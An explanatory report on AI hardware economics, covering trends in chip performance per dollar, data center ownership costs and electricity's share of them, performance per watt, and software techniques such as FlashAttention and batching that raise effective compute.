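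Short formats still inflate the measure in one case, the GB300, which does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, instead of the usual twice as many. It therefore counts as about 3.8 H100s by total processing performance, but only 2.5 by 8-bit speed, the basis for H100-equivalents. Using 8-bit speed lowers its performance per dollar from 2.33 to about 1.55, below that of the older GB200, and lowers the average for the last quarter of 2025 by 18%. An analyst who applies the 49% trend to a budget and reports the result in H100-equivalents mixes two measures and will overestimate what the newest chips add.

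### Which price to use

Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI assembles its figures from news reports, executives' remarks and analysts' estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Other reports put the H100's price between $20,000 and $40,000. Some of that range comes from comparing single chips with complete servers, because an eight-chip H100 server cost about 38% more than its chips. Using server prices lowers performance per dollar by more than a quarter, but it changes the growth rate only if the markup for the rest of the server changes.

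Prices also affect the estimated number of chips, because Nvidia reports quarterly revenue but not units. Epoch AI divides the revenue by an assumed price, so if that price is too high, the estimated number of chips is too low. This may have happened with Blackwell, since Huang's disclosures imply that 3 million chips had shipped by October 2025, excluding China, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. If overestimated prices explain the whole gap, Blackwell chips cost 15% less than Epoch AI assumed and gave 18% more performance per dollar. Epoch AI lists other possible explanations, including cheaper Blackwell variants and a mistaken split of revenue between chip generations.

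The disclosed totals have also influenced the assumed prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. After the fix, the model estimated more H100 and H200 sales than Nvidia appeared to have made, so the researchers raised the assumed prices slightly. The estimated total was then almost the same as before the fix.

All these are purchase prices. Hourly rental prices, which rose in 2026, also depend on how scarce chips are.

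Correcting for inflation raises Epoch AI's estimate of growth in performance per dollar only from 45% to 49% a year. A chip that keeps the same price gets slightly cheaper in constant 2025 dollars, so the GB200's performance per dollar rises from 1.72 to 1.76 in a year.

### How to weight the chips

A plain average of the six rows for the last quarter of 2025 is 2.96, which is 27% higher than the average weighted by spending. It overstates what buyers got because it gives Trainium2, with 2% of spending, the same weight as the GB300, with 53%.

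Tracking only the chip with the highest performance per dollar would be worse. The TPU v6e has led the table on that measure since it appeared in 2024, so this method would show almost no progress in 2025, the year the average buyer gained most. It would also rely on a price that only Google could get.

### Custom chips priced at cost

For TPUs and Trainium chips, Epoch AI uses the price Google and Amazon pay the companies that produce them. That price includes the producer's profit, but it doesn't include any profit for Google or Amazon or what they pay their own chip designers. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's full profit, from which Nvidia also pays for chip design and software.

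Google's main partner is Broadcom, which probably keeps about 60% of the price Google pays as gross profit. A TPU v6e costs Broadcom $1,600 to $1,900 to make and costs Google about $4,100. The newer TPU v7, also called Ironwood, costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 and Google about $12,000. The $4,000 price estimate for Trainium2 comes from a single research firm, SemiAnalysis. Trainium2 has two thirds of the H100's rated speed, so at that price it appears to offer more than four times as much rated speed per dollar.

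Outside buyers pay more for TPUs than Google does, and some now buy them outright. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026) reports two orders by Anthropic worth $21 billion in total. According to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое*, Morgan Stanley expects Google to make a 30% gross margin on its TPU sales. At that margin, a TPU v7 that costs Google $12,000 would sell for about $17,100. The higher price lowers the chip's performance per dollar from 5.0 to 3.5 times the H100's, still well above the GB300's 2.33.

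Measured speeds reduce the TPU's advantage further, at least for training. The UBS analyst quoted by Mint judges that the TPU v7 roughly matches a GB300 at inference but trains models only half as fast. If a GB300 costs $43,000, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a $12,000 TPU does about 80% more training per dollar than the GB300, and a $17,100 TPU does about 25% more.

These accounting differences will matter more as custom chips become more common. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. If a tenth of all spending moved from the GB300 to the TPU v7 at Google's cost, average performance per dollar would rise by about 12% even if neither chip improved.

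### Where the gains come from

Part of the gain comes from adding transistors. The P100 has 15.3 billion and the GB300 has 208 billion, nearly 14 times as many. Manufacturers can now pack transistors more densely and build larger packages. Each Blackwell chip joins two large pieces of silicon, while Hopper had one. Broadcom's newest packaging allows more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon, compared with about 2,500 for the conventional method, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). A larger package costs more to make, so it raises a chip's speed more than its performance per dollar.

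If the GB300 has 14 times the transistors and 200 times the total processing performance, each transistor contributes about 15 times as much. Much of this gain comes from matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, the main operation in AI models, and use less of the chip for general-purpose control. An earlier Epoch AI hardware study, reposted by ALLPCB, estimated that 16-bit matrix units are roughly 10 times as fast as ordinary FP32 arithmetic. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, and the matrix units themselves account for the remaining factor of five.

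Lower precision helps because circuits for shorter numbers take less space and the chip has fewer bits to move. Measuring chips by total processing performance removes most of this gain from the trend, but a developer who can use the shorter format still benefits.

Changes in profit margins can raise or lower price-performance without any change in the technology. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the Blackwell chip inside the GB200, costs about $6,400 to produce. It would sell for $25,600 at a gross margin of 75%, or $16,000 at Broadcom's margin of 60%. At the lower price, a dollar would buy 60% more computing, a larger gain than in a typical year of progress. Strong competition could therefore produce a one-time jump in price-performance beyond what engineering alone would achieve.

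### Earlier estimates

In 2022 Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Many were ordinary graphics cards. Epoch AI rated the GPUs by FP32 speed, dated each by its release and weighted every model equally, regardless of sales. It also reviewed older work, including a 2019 analysis by Bergal that shows how much the number format alone can change the result.

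| Chips and measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal, FP32 | 4.4 years | 17% |
| Bergal, FP16 | 3.0 years | 26% |
| Bergal, FP16 with a combined multiply-and-add operation | 1.8 years | 47% |
| All 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 91 of these GPUs, FP16 | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 26 GPUs used in AI research, FP32 | 2.1 years | 40% |
| 57 GPUs with the best value in their month, FP32 | 2.95 years | 26% |

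Bergal's fastest trend relied on only nine data points. The highest estimate that Epoch AI reviewed was the Median Group's 2018 figure of 59% a year. The group later corrected errors in the data behind that figure.

The 2022 study suggested that growth may have been faster for GPUs used in AI research because laboratories had started to spend more on top models, rather than because the chips themselves improved faster. The difference from the full set of GPUs wasn't statistically significant. The study's overall estimate was a doubling time of about 2.5 years, with anything below two years implausible.

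Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 1.7 years is below that limit, but it doesn't show that the 2022 study was wrong about its own period. The new study covers only data center chips, counts the matrix units, and ends just after the shift to Blackwell. It also weights chips by spending, so it includes the change in buying habits that the 2022 study was designed to exclude. This makes the new study better for estimating how much compute a budget buys, while the older approach is more informative about chip technology.

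Until 2026 Epoch AI published a figure of 37% a year, or a doubling time of 2.2 years. That is just inside the new study's interval of 36% to 66%, so the apparent acceleration could partly reflect the choice of method and dates. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still presents an FP32 series in constant 2024 dollars, with a warning that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

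### Rubin and other chips of 2026

Nvidia's Rubin generation followed Blackwell in the second half of 2026. Hashrate Index lists its 4-bit speed as 35 quadrillion operations a second for training and 50 quadrillion for inference, compared with 15 quadrillion for the GB300. According to Tom's Hardware, Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia charges large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin chip. A rack of 72 costs them about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* puts the price increase for the chips alone at 57%.

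By the training figure, Rubin provides about 1.5 times as much computing as the GB300 per dollar spent on chips, but only 1.2 times as much per dollar spent on racks. By the inference figure, the ratios are 2.1 and 1.7. Rubin arrived more than a year after the GB300, so growth of 49% a year implies a gain of at least 1.5 times. For training, the gain per dollar of chips roughly matches that, but the gain per dollar of racks falls well short. Memory now makes up about a quarter of the rack's cost, and its price has risen sharply.

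Other reported prices lead to a different estimate. A Tom's Hardware source put the price of a GB300 rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, and quotes for Rubin racks ranged from $5 million to $8.8 million. At those prices, Rubin would offer 1.6 to 3.0 times as much training speed per dollar as the GB300. Narrowing that range will require actual sales data.

Rubin's rated training speed is 2.3 times that of the GB300, but early benchmarks show a somewhat smaller gain. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Rubin was up to twice as fast per chip as the GB300 in MLPerf Training v6.1, an industry benchmark.

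Google split its eighth TPU generation into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* puts the 8t's speed at 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations for the TPU v7. The 8t's total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length, is 37% higher, although it does 2.7 times as many operations a second. AMD's MI455X is rated at 40 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, a higher rated speed than Rubin's. Without prices for these chips, nobody outside the companies can say which offers the best value.

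### What rated speed leaves out

To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's active parameters and stored data about the conversation from memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* explains that a chip serving few users at once does only one or two operations for every byte it reads, although its design allows for 200 or 300. Its arithmetic units are then idle most of the time. Serving many users together reduces this idle time because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them.

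Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, has improved more slowly than computing speed. The hardware study reposted by ALLPCB found that bandwidth doubles about every 4.1 years and computing speed every 2.3 years. According to Wing VC, bandwidth grew 11-fold from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to Rubin. Total processing performance grew 28-fold, and the price of a chip rose from about $12,000 to $55,000. A dollar therefore buys six times as much rated computing as in 2020, a gain of 35% a year, but only 2.4 times as much bandwidth, a gain of 16% a year.

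Epoch AI's study treats the H100 and H200 as the same chip because their rated speeds are equal. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and Wing VC puts its throughput at up to 1.9 times the H100's.

Rated speed can also understate progress. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. It estimates how many long agentic tasks a chip can serve at once, each with about 262,000 tokens already in memory, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this index, a GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s. At about 1.65 times the price, it offers nearly five times as much capacity per dollar, twice the gain in the sales study. The next step is much smaller, as Rubin has the capacity of about 2.2 GB300s. The index is a modelled estimate,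 and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

Networking determines how well thousands of chips work together on one problem. Google can connect 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips in a single cluster, while Nvidia's fastest links join at most 576 chips. A cluster of slower chips can therefore compete for large training runs. Comparing individual chips by rated performance and price leaves out this advantage and the cost of most network equipment.

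Sellers sometimes use these omissions to make claims that are hard to check. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the TPU 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" Rubin's. The 8i has less than a third of Rubin's rated training speed and about 40% of its memory bandwidth, so any advantage would have to come from networking, software or a favorable choice of task.

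Better software can make a chip faster long after it is sold. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that better software made AMD's existing chips about 20% faster in the latest round of tests, and Nvidia's 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model. Rated speeds exclude these gains. An analyst who uses measured speeds and also adds a separate allowance for better software may count some of the gains twice.

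## Work out the cost of an hour of computing and the share of electricity in it

A buyer of AI chips also has to pay for servers, a network, a building and electricity. In 2026 Epoch AI added up these costs for a hypothetical site, typical of those owned by large US cloud companies, that runs Nvidia's GB200 servers on grid power. Its computing equipment draws up to one gigawatt (GW). The total cost of ownership, which spreads the price of equipment and buildings over their lifetimes, came to $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt.

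### From purchase price to yearly cost

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To add the two, the model multiplies each purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which is the yearly capital charge from the levelised cost of electricity:

> Capital recovery factor = *r*(1 + *r*)^*n* ÷ ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the life of the equipment in years and *r* is the yearly return that investors and lenders expect. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. A five-year life and a 6.4% return, for example, would give a factor of 0.24. Servers bought for $100 then cost $24 a year, of which $20 repays the price and about $4 is interest. Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost in the model is only the return on the money tied up in it.

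Servers account for 60% of the yearly total, or $5.1 billion, which implies a purchase price of about $21 billion. The published totals and the two factors are enough to estimate the rest:

| Item | Purchase price | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Building, cooling and substations | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Network | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
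| Electricity | none | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, labor, taxes, water and land | small | $0.3 billion | 4% |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion | 100% |

The split between building and network costs is rough, because rounding in the published figures could shift two or three billion dollars of purchase price from one to the other. Epoch AI gives the same order, with servers, the facility and networking as the three largest costs.

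Taxes are low partly because most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax and many reduce property taxes. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a 100-megawatt US site $338 million over its life. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million.

### The electricity bill and the cost of a chip-hour

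The model's electricity bill is a single multiplication:

> 1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh = $591 million a year

The 1.14 adds cooling and electrical losses to the power that the computing equipment draws. The 0.71 is power utilisation, the average share of its rated power that the equipment draws. It doesn't measure how many hours the chips work or how much of their rated speed they reach. The electricity price is an average of state industrial prices in 2024, weighted by the number of data center projects in each state.

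Electricity costs $591 million a year, or 7% of the site's total yearly cost. Halving its price would cut the total by only 3.5%. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026. If the site's whole electricity price rose by that much, its total cost would rise by only about 5%.

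The cost of a chip-hour depends on how many chips a gigawatt supports. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GB200 chips use a little over 200 megawatts. At 2.1 kilowatts each, a gigawatt supports about 480,000 chips. Each chip costs roughly $17,700 a year, or $2.02 for every hour of the year, including 14 cents for electricity.

Cheaper solar panels barely change the cost of computing. Halving the price of solar modules saved about $10 per megawatt-hour at the Las Vegas plant with gas backup. The gigawatt site uses 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so the same reduction would save it $71 million a year, or 0.8% of the cost of computing.

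The life of the equipment affects the yearly cost far more than electricity does. Epoch AI calculates that this cost would be about $13 billion if the servers and network lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Extending their life to seven years would therefore save $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times the electricity bill, but it would also mean running older chips while competitors use newer ones.

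Construction costs can also outweigh a change in the price of power. Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) reports an estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield that new data centers in the United States and Canada cost $17.6 million per megawatt, excluding chips. That is nearly $4 million per megawatt more than the building in the model seems to cost. If the two figures cover the same items, the difference adds about $0.5 billion a year, almost as much as the electricity costs.

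### Free power for a quarter of the time

Suppose a solar plant gives away its power, but only for a quarter of the hours in a year. The data center saves its $591 million electricity bill and still pays $7.9 billion for everything else. Treating the 71% as a proxy for the share of hours worked, the cost of each useful hour for the whole site is:

> Grid power: $8.5 billion ÷ (71% of 8,760 hours) = $1.37 million
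>
> Free power: $7.9 billion ÷ (25% of 8,760 hours) = $3.61 million

Computing on free power that is available for a quarter of the year costs 2.6 times as much as computing on grid power, because the chips stand idle the rest of the time. To match the grid, the free power would have to be available for 66% of the hours, or the site's other costs would have to fall by 96%.

The proxy probably makes intermittent power look better than it is. Chips can work around the clock while drawing 71% of their rated power, and if the grid-powered chips did so, the penalty would be a factor of 3.7. The example also leaves out the difficulty of stopping and restarting long jobs, and batteries, which could store some of the power for use at night. Lightly used chips might last longer, but newer designs would make them obsolete just as soon.

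In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed model to show how much it is worth paying to avoid idle chips. They simulated off-grid sites hour by hour across the continental United States and valued an hour of an H100's time at its rental price, $2.40. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 0.91 kilowatts on average during training, so each kilowatt-hour supports about $2.63 of computing, more than 30 times the price of grid electricity.

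Raising the share of hours with full power from 90% to 99% was worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra panels and batteries cost less than that in every US climate zone except Seattle's. Based on the value of the computing alone, raising the share further to 99.9% wasn't worth the expense in any zone.

Newkirk and colleagues also add the chips' rental price to a site's costs for every hour that the chips can't run because the power supply is still being built. For 100,000 H100s, that comes to $2.1 billion a year. With this cost included, off-grid solar, which they assume takes two years to build, is the cheapest option in 85% of locations, even though grid electricity is usually cheaper.

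That charge looks too high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs about a third as much per megawatt, and they point out that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A company that hasn't yet bought its chips loses the income from them but also avoids paying for them during the delay. At a third of $2.40, a chip-hour would be worth 80 cents. In the median location, Newkirk and colleagues' solar design is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth at least $1.61, so at 80 cents the grid would be the better choice in most of the country.

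### Other estimates and larger shares

In the Carnegie model, electricity at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs less than 5% of a US site's revenue. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at 7%, mainly because it is a share of cost, which is smaller than revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect a 100-megawatt site to earn nearly $200 million a month. That is nearly $24 million per megawatt a year, almost three times the cost in Epoch AI's model.

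They also cite the investment firm New Street Research, which assumes more expensive power and finds that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. In Epoch AI's model, $24 billion of servers and networks written off evenly over five years loses $4.8 billion a year, about eight times the electricity bill. Both estimates rely on assumed equipment lives and on prices that companies rarely disclose.

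The share rises when power is expensive or the equipment costs little. The table changes one input of Epoch AI's model at a time:

| Case | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lasts three years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
| Original model, 8.34 cents per kWh | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Firm solar in Las Vegas, 11.3 cents | $0.80 billion | $8.7 billion | 9% |
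| Grid power at twice the price | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Off-grid solar in West Texas, 27 cents | $1.91 billion | $9.8 billion | 19% |
| Servers and network already paid off | $0.59 billion | $2.7 billion | 22% |

The West Texas price comes from Newkirk and colleagues, in 2022 dollars. It is more than double the Las Vegas price, and their design has to meet a stricter standard, carrying the full load in 99% of hours and allowing for aging panels and batteries. The price is 27 cents if the site distributes direct current, which chips and batteries use anyway, and 33 cents with conventional alternating current. Electricity from on-site gas plants of 10 to 20 megawatts can be just as expensive, at 25 to 30 cents, but large plants approach grid prices.

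Even at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is less than a fifth of the total cost of an hour of computing. It would have to cost about $1.12 to make up half.

The last row of the table describes an owner who has paid off the chips and cannot sell them. Electricity is one of this owner's few remaining costs, so its price affects when the owner switches the chips off. Landlords who rent out data center space are in a similar position, because their tenants bring the servers. McKinsey compared data centers across countries on this basis and found that electricity prices and cooling needs explained the differences in cost. That finding doesn't apply to the full cost of computing, which includes the chips.

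Newer equipment lowers electricity's share of the cost again. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* reports that large cloud companies now expect to pay $45 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt. If the price is $50 billion and the whole increase is spent on servers, the yearly cost rises to about $11.4 billion and electricity's share falls to 5%.

### Where the power goes

Less than half of the power at an AI site reaches the chips. Epoch AI traced the rest for a site with GB200 servers at peak load by multiplying three overheads:

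> 1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (switches and other equipment) × 1.4 (cooling and losses) = 2.44

Out of 1,000 megawatts at the site's power connection, the AI chips use about 410 and the other parts of the servers, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, use about 215. Network switches and management computers use another 90. The remaining 285 go to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Each watt used by an AI chip therefore requires 2.44 watts at the power connection.

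The number 1.14 means different things in the electricity bill and in the breakdown. In the bill, it is the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to the power of the computing equipment, averaged over a year. In the breakdown, it accounts for the extra power used by computing equipment outside the servers, and the 1.4 is the PUE at peak load, when the need for cooling is greatest. An analyst should use the average PUE to estimate the bill and the peak PUE to size the power connection. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site needs a connection of about 1.4 GW, although it draws 0.81 GW on average.

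The same distinction applies to the world total. Epoch AI uses the chips' rated power and an overhead factor of 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. If every chip had been running and the model's averages had held everywhere, they would have drawn about 17 GW.

Prices per gigawatt also depend on which power is counted. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. A gigawatt of servers needs 1.14 GW of computing equipment in all, so that estimate equals about $39 billion per gigawatt of equipment, close to the model's $38 billion. It equals only $28 billion per gigawatt at the power connection. Bloomberg's estimate of $30 billion for a one-gigawatt site in Texas, reported by Exame, would fit that figure if it refers to the whole site.

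Nvidia divides the losses differently. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports the company's claim that cooling, distribution and conversion take 20% of a site's power, and that badly configured racks, failures and restarts waste another 10%. The 20% falls between Epoch AI's yearly average of 12% and its peak of 29%. The 10% is a different kind of loss, because that power reaches the computers but produces nothing useful. Nvidia has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these losses, because it is working with a builder of power and cooling systems on data centers that would reduce them.

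### Performance per watt

Chips do much more computing per watt than they did a decade ago. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares the energy that Nvidia's data center chips need for a trillion 16-bit operations, at their rated speed and power:

| Chip | Year | Joules per trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14.14 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.28 |
| B200 | 2024 | 0.44 |

The energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 31% a year over the period, so computing per watt grew by about 45% a year. Most of the gain came between the P100 and the A100, which has matrix units, when efficiency rose by 82% a year. Between the A100 and the B200, it rose by 31% a year. Measured in each chip's shortest number format instead, energy per operation fell by 42% a year, so operations per watt grew by 72%. As with price-performance, part of that faster growth comes from less precise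 arithmetic.

Other measures give similar rates. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) looked at the best chips from several companies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which has more recent data on whole sites, reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, so computing per watt has grown by roughly 43% a year. Because Epoch AI rounds the doubling times to whole months, the true rate could be between about 26% and 63%.

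If chips become 40% more efficient, a company needs 29% less power for the same amount of computing. That lowers its electricity bill by an amount equal to 2% of the total cost. It can save even more, up to another 6%, by putting up a smaller building with less cooling equipment.

If the company can't get more power, the same gain gives it 40% more computing from the connection it already has. This second effect is usually worth much more. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that power for new data centers is now so hard to secure that designers value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost. The paper shows steady improvement over five generations of Google's chips, but it uses rated speed and power, and Google's engineers recommend measuring real workloads instead.

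The two effects can lead to opposite decisions about old chips. An A100 uses almost three times as much energy per 16-bit operation as a B200. If electricity makes up 7% of the cost of computing on new chips, an A100 uses electricity worth about 20% of that cost to do the same work. An owner with spare power should therefore keep running A100s that are already paid off. But at a site with no spare power, replacing them with B200s would nearly triple its 16-bit computing capacity.

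## Estimate what software adds

A site with no spare power can also get more computing out of the chips it already has by improving its software. The output of an AMD MI355X chip serving the language model Qwen3.5 rose from 192 tokens a second in February 2026 to 3,660 in May, according to Wing VC. This roughly 19-fold increase followed three changes that developers made to an open-source program for running models.

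Software adds to available compute in three ways. It can get more useful work from each chip, which raises utilisation. New algorithms can reach the same result with less computation, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Easier tools can let more developers use more kinds of chips. These effects are hard to separate because any of them can lower the price of using a model.

### More useful work from each chip

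Well-tuned training runs typically use 35% to 50% of a chip's rated speed, and poorly tuned ones as little as 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Going from 20% to 40% adds as much compute as doubling the number of chips. But a developer already at 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5, by reaching 100%, so utilisation can't keep compounding for decades as price-performance can.

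Chips lose the rest of their speed mostly by waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers look for the cause by comparing two times:

> Time for a step = the longer of (operations ÷ chip speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises developers to compare measured speeds with this kind of limit. If the speeds fall short, the software needs more work, such as splitting the model among chips differently or writing custom kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one step of the model's arithmetic on a chip.

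### How FlashAttention reduces memory traffic

The best-known kernel of this kind speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Every token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The model multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values.

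A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. A simple program writes the scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights and reads those back. This moves 537 megabytes, which takes an H100 about 160 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 35 microseconds. A large model repeats this calculation many times in every layer.

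FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper of the same name, never stores the full table of scores. It proceeds as follows:

1. Load a block of queries into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.
2. Load a block of keys and values, and calculate the scores for this block only.
3. Add the block's weights to a running total, and its weighted values to a running sum.
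4. Discard the scores and repeat with the next block of keys and values.
5. After the last block, divide the sum by the total and write the result to main memory.

The difficulty is in the third step. A token with score *s* gets a weight proportional to e^s, and chips first subtract the largest score so that the numbers don't overflow. The program doesn't know the largest score until it has seen every block, so it has to correct its running figures whenever a larger one turns up. Take four tokens with scores 2, 1, 3 and 0 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, in blocks of two:

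> First block, largest score 2: total = 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368; sum = 1 × 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36
>
> Largest score is now 3: multiply both by e^(2−3) = 0.368, which gives 0.503 and 6.39
>
> Second block: total = 0.503 + 1 + e^(−3) = 1.553; sum = 6.39 + 1 × 30 + 0.050 × 40 = 38.38
>
> Result: 38.38 ÷ 1.553 = 24.71

Calculating all four weights at once also gives 24.71, so the method is exact. In a test by Dao and colleagues with GPT-2 on an A100, it cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. But the number of operations rose by 13%, because the method recalculates the scores during training instead of storing them.

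A kernel tuned for one chip can run inefficiently on the next. The second version of FlashAttention reached 50% to 73% of the A100's rated speed but only about 35% of the H100's. A third version, written to use the H100's new features, reached up to 75%, but it came out in July 2024, nearly two years after the H100 went on sale. Part of a new chip's rated performance is therefore unavailable until software is written to use it.

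### Precision, batching and caching

When a model answers a request, the chips first process the whole input at once and store intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. This stage, called prefill, keeps the arithmetic units busy. The model then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode, where memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. For a batch of *B* users, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

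> Arithmetic: 1.5 × *B*
>
> Memory: 869 + 0.5 × *B*

The 869 milliseconds are the time needed to read 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers, whether the rack serves 100 users or 800. The rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and 667,000 with 869 users. Beyond 869 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic, so adding users only slows everyone's answers.

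Storing parameters at low precision shortens the time needed to read them. The parameters fit into 500 gigabytes because each takes 4 bits. Developers give each small group of parameters a shared scaling factor, so that 16 possible values are enough for each parameter. At 16 bits, the parameters would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and the rack would produce only about 28,000 tokens a second for 100 users. Training is more sensitive to rounding, because many of its adjustments are tiny. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training its V3 model at 8 bits in 2024, two years after the H100 introduced hardware for that format. Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widespread.

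The formulas assume chunked prefill, in which the chips start on the next batch's input while memory is busy with the current batch's answers. If the rack processed input and generated answers one after the other, a batch of 869 users would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3. Speculative decoding uses a small model that predicts several tokens ahead and a large model that then checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

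Caching matters most for agents, which send the same growing conversation back to the model after every step. In Li's Inference Performance Index, which measures agentic capacity, each request adds only about 1,000 new tokens to the 262,000 already in the cache. Without the cache, the chips would have to process all 262,000 again each time. But the cache has to be on the machine that handles the request. According to SemiAnalysis, operators must therefore route each conversation to the machine that holds its cache or move the cache quickly between machines, and shift long conversations to cheaper memory or disks.

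Real systems fall well short of these calculations. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. With speculative decoding and these losses, one rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second instead of 640,000. The 30% figure partly reflects time chips spend exchanging data with each other, so better software can recover only some of the loss.

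The workload makes an even larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for inputs of 128,000. Large batches also don't suit some uses, such as live voice, which needs very fast responses. Companies such as OpenAI are considering specialised chips for live voice that serve fewer users at higher speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*.

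### How much of the growth in inference capacity is software

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated the 4.6-fold growth in agentic capacity (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) by applying this index to all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit computing capacity grew about 1.8-fold.

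None of this is a measured software gain. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* notes that the index accounts for low-precision formats but not for software maturity. Most of the growth came from the switch to Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 these chips provided 73% of agentic capacity and 50% of peak computing, so they had 2.7 times as much agentic capacity per unit of peak computing as all other chips combined. Growth will probably slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier.

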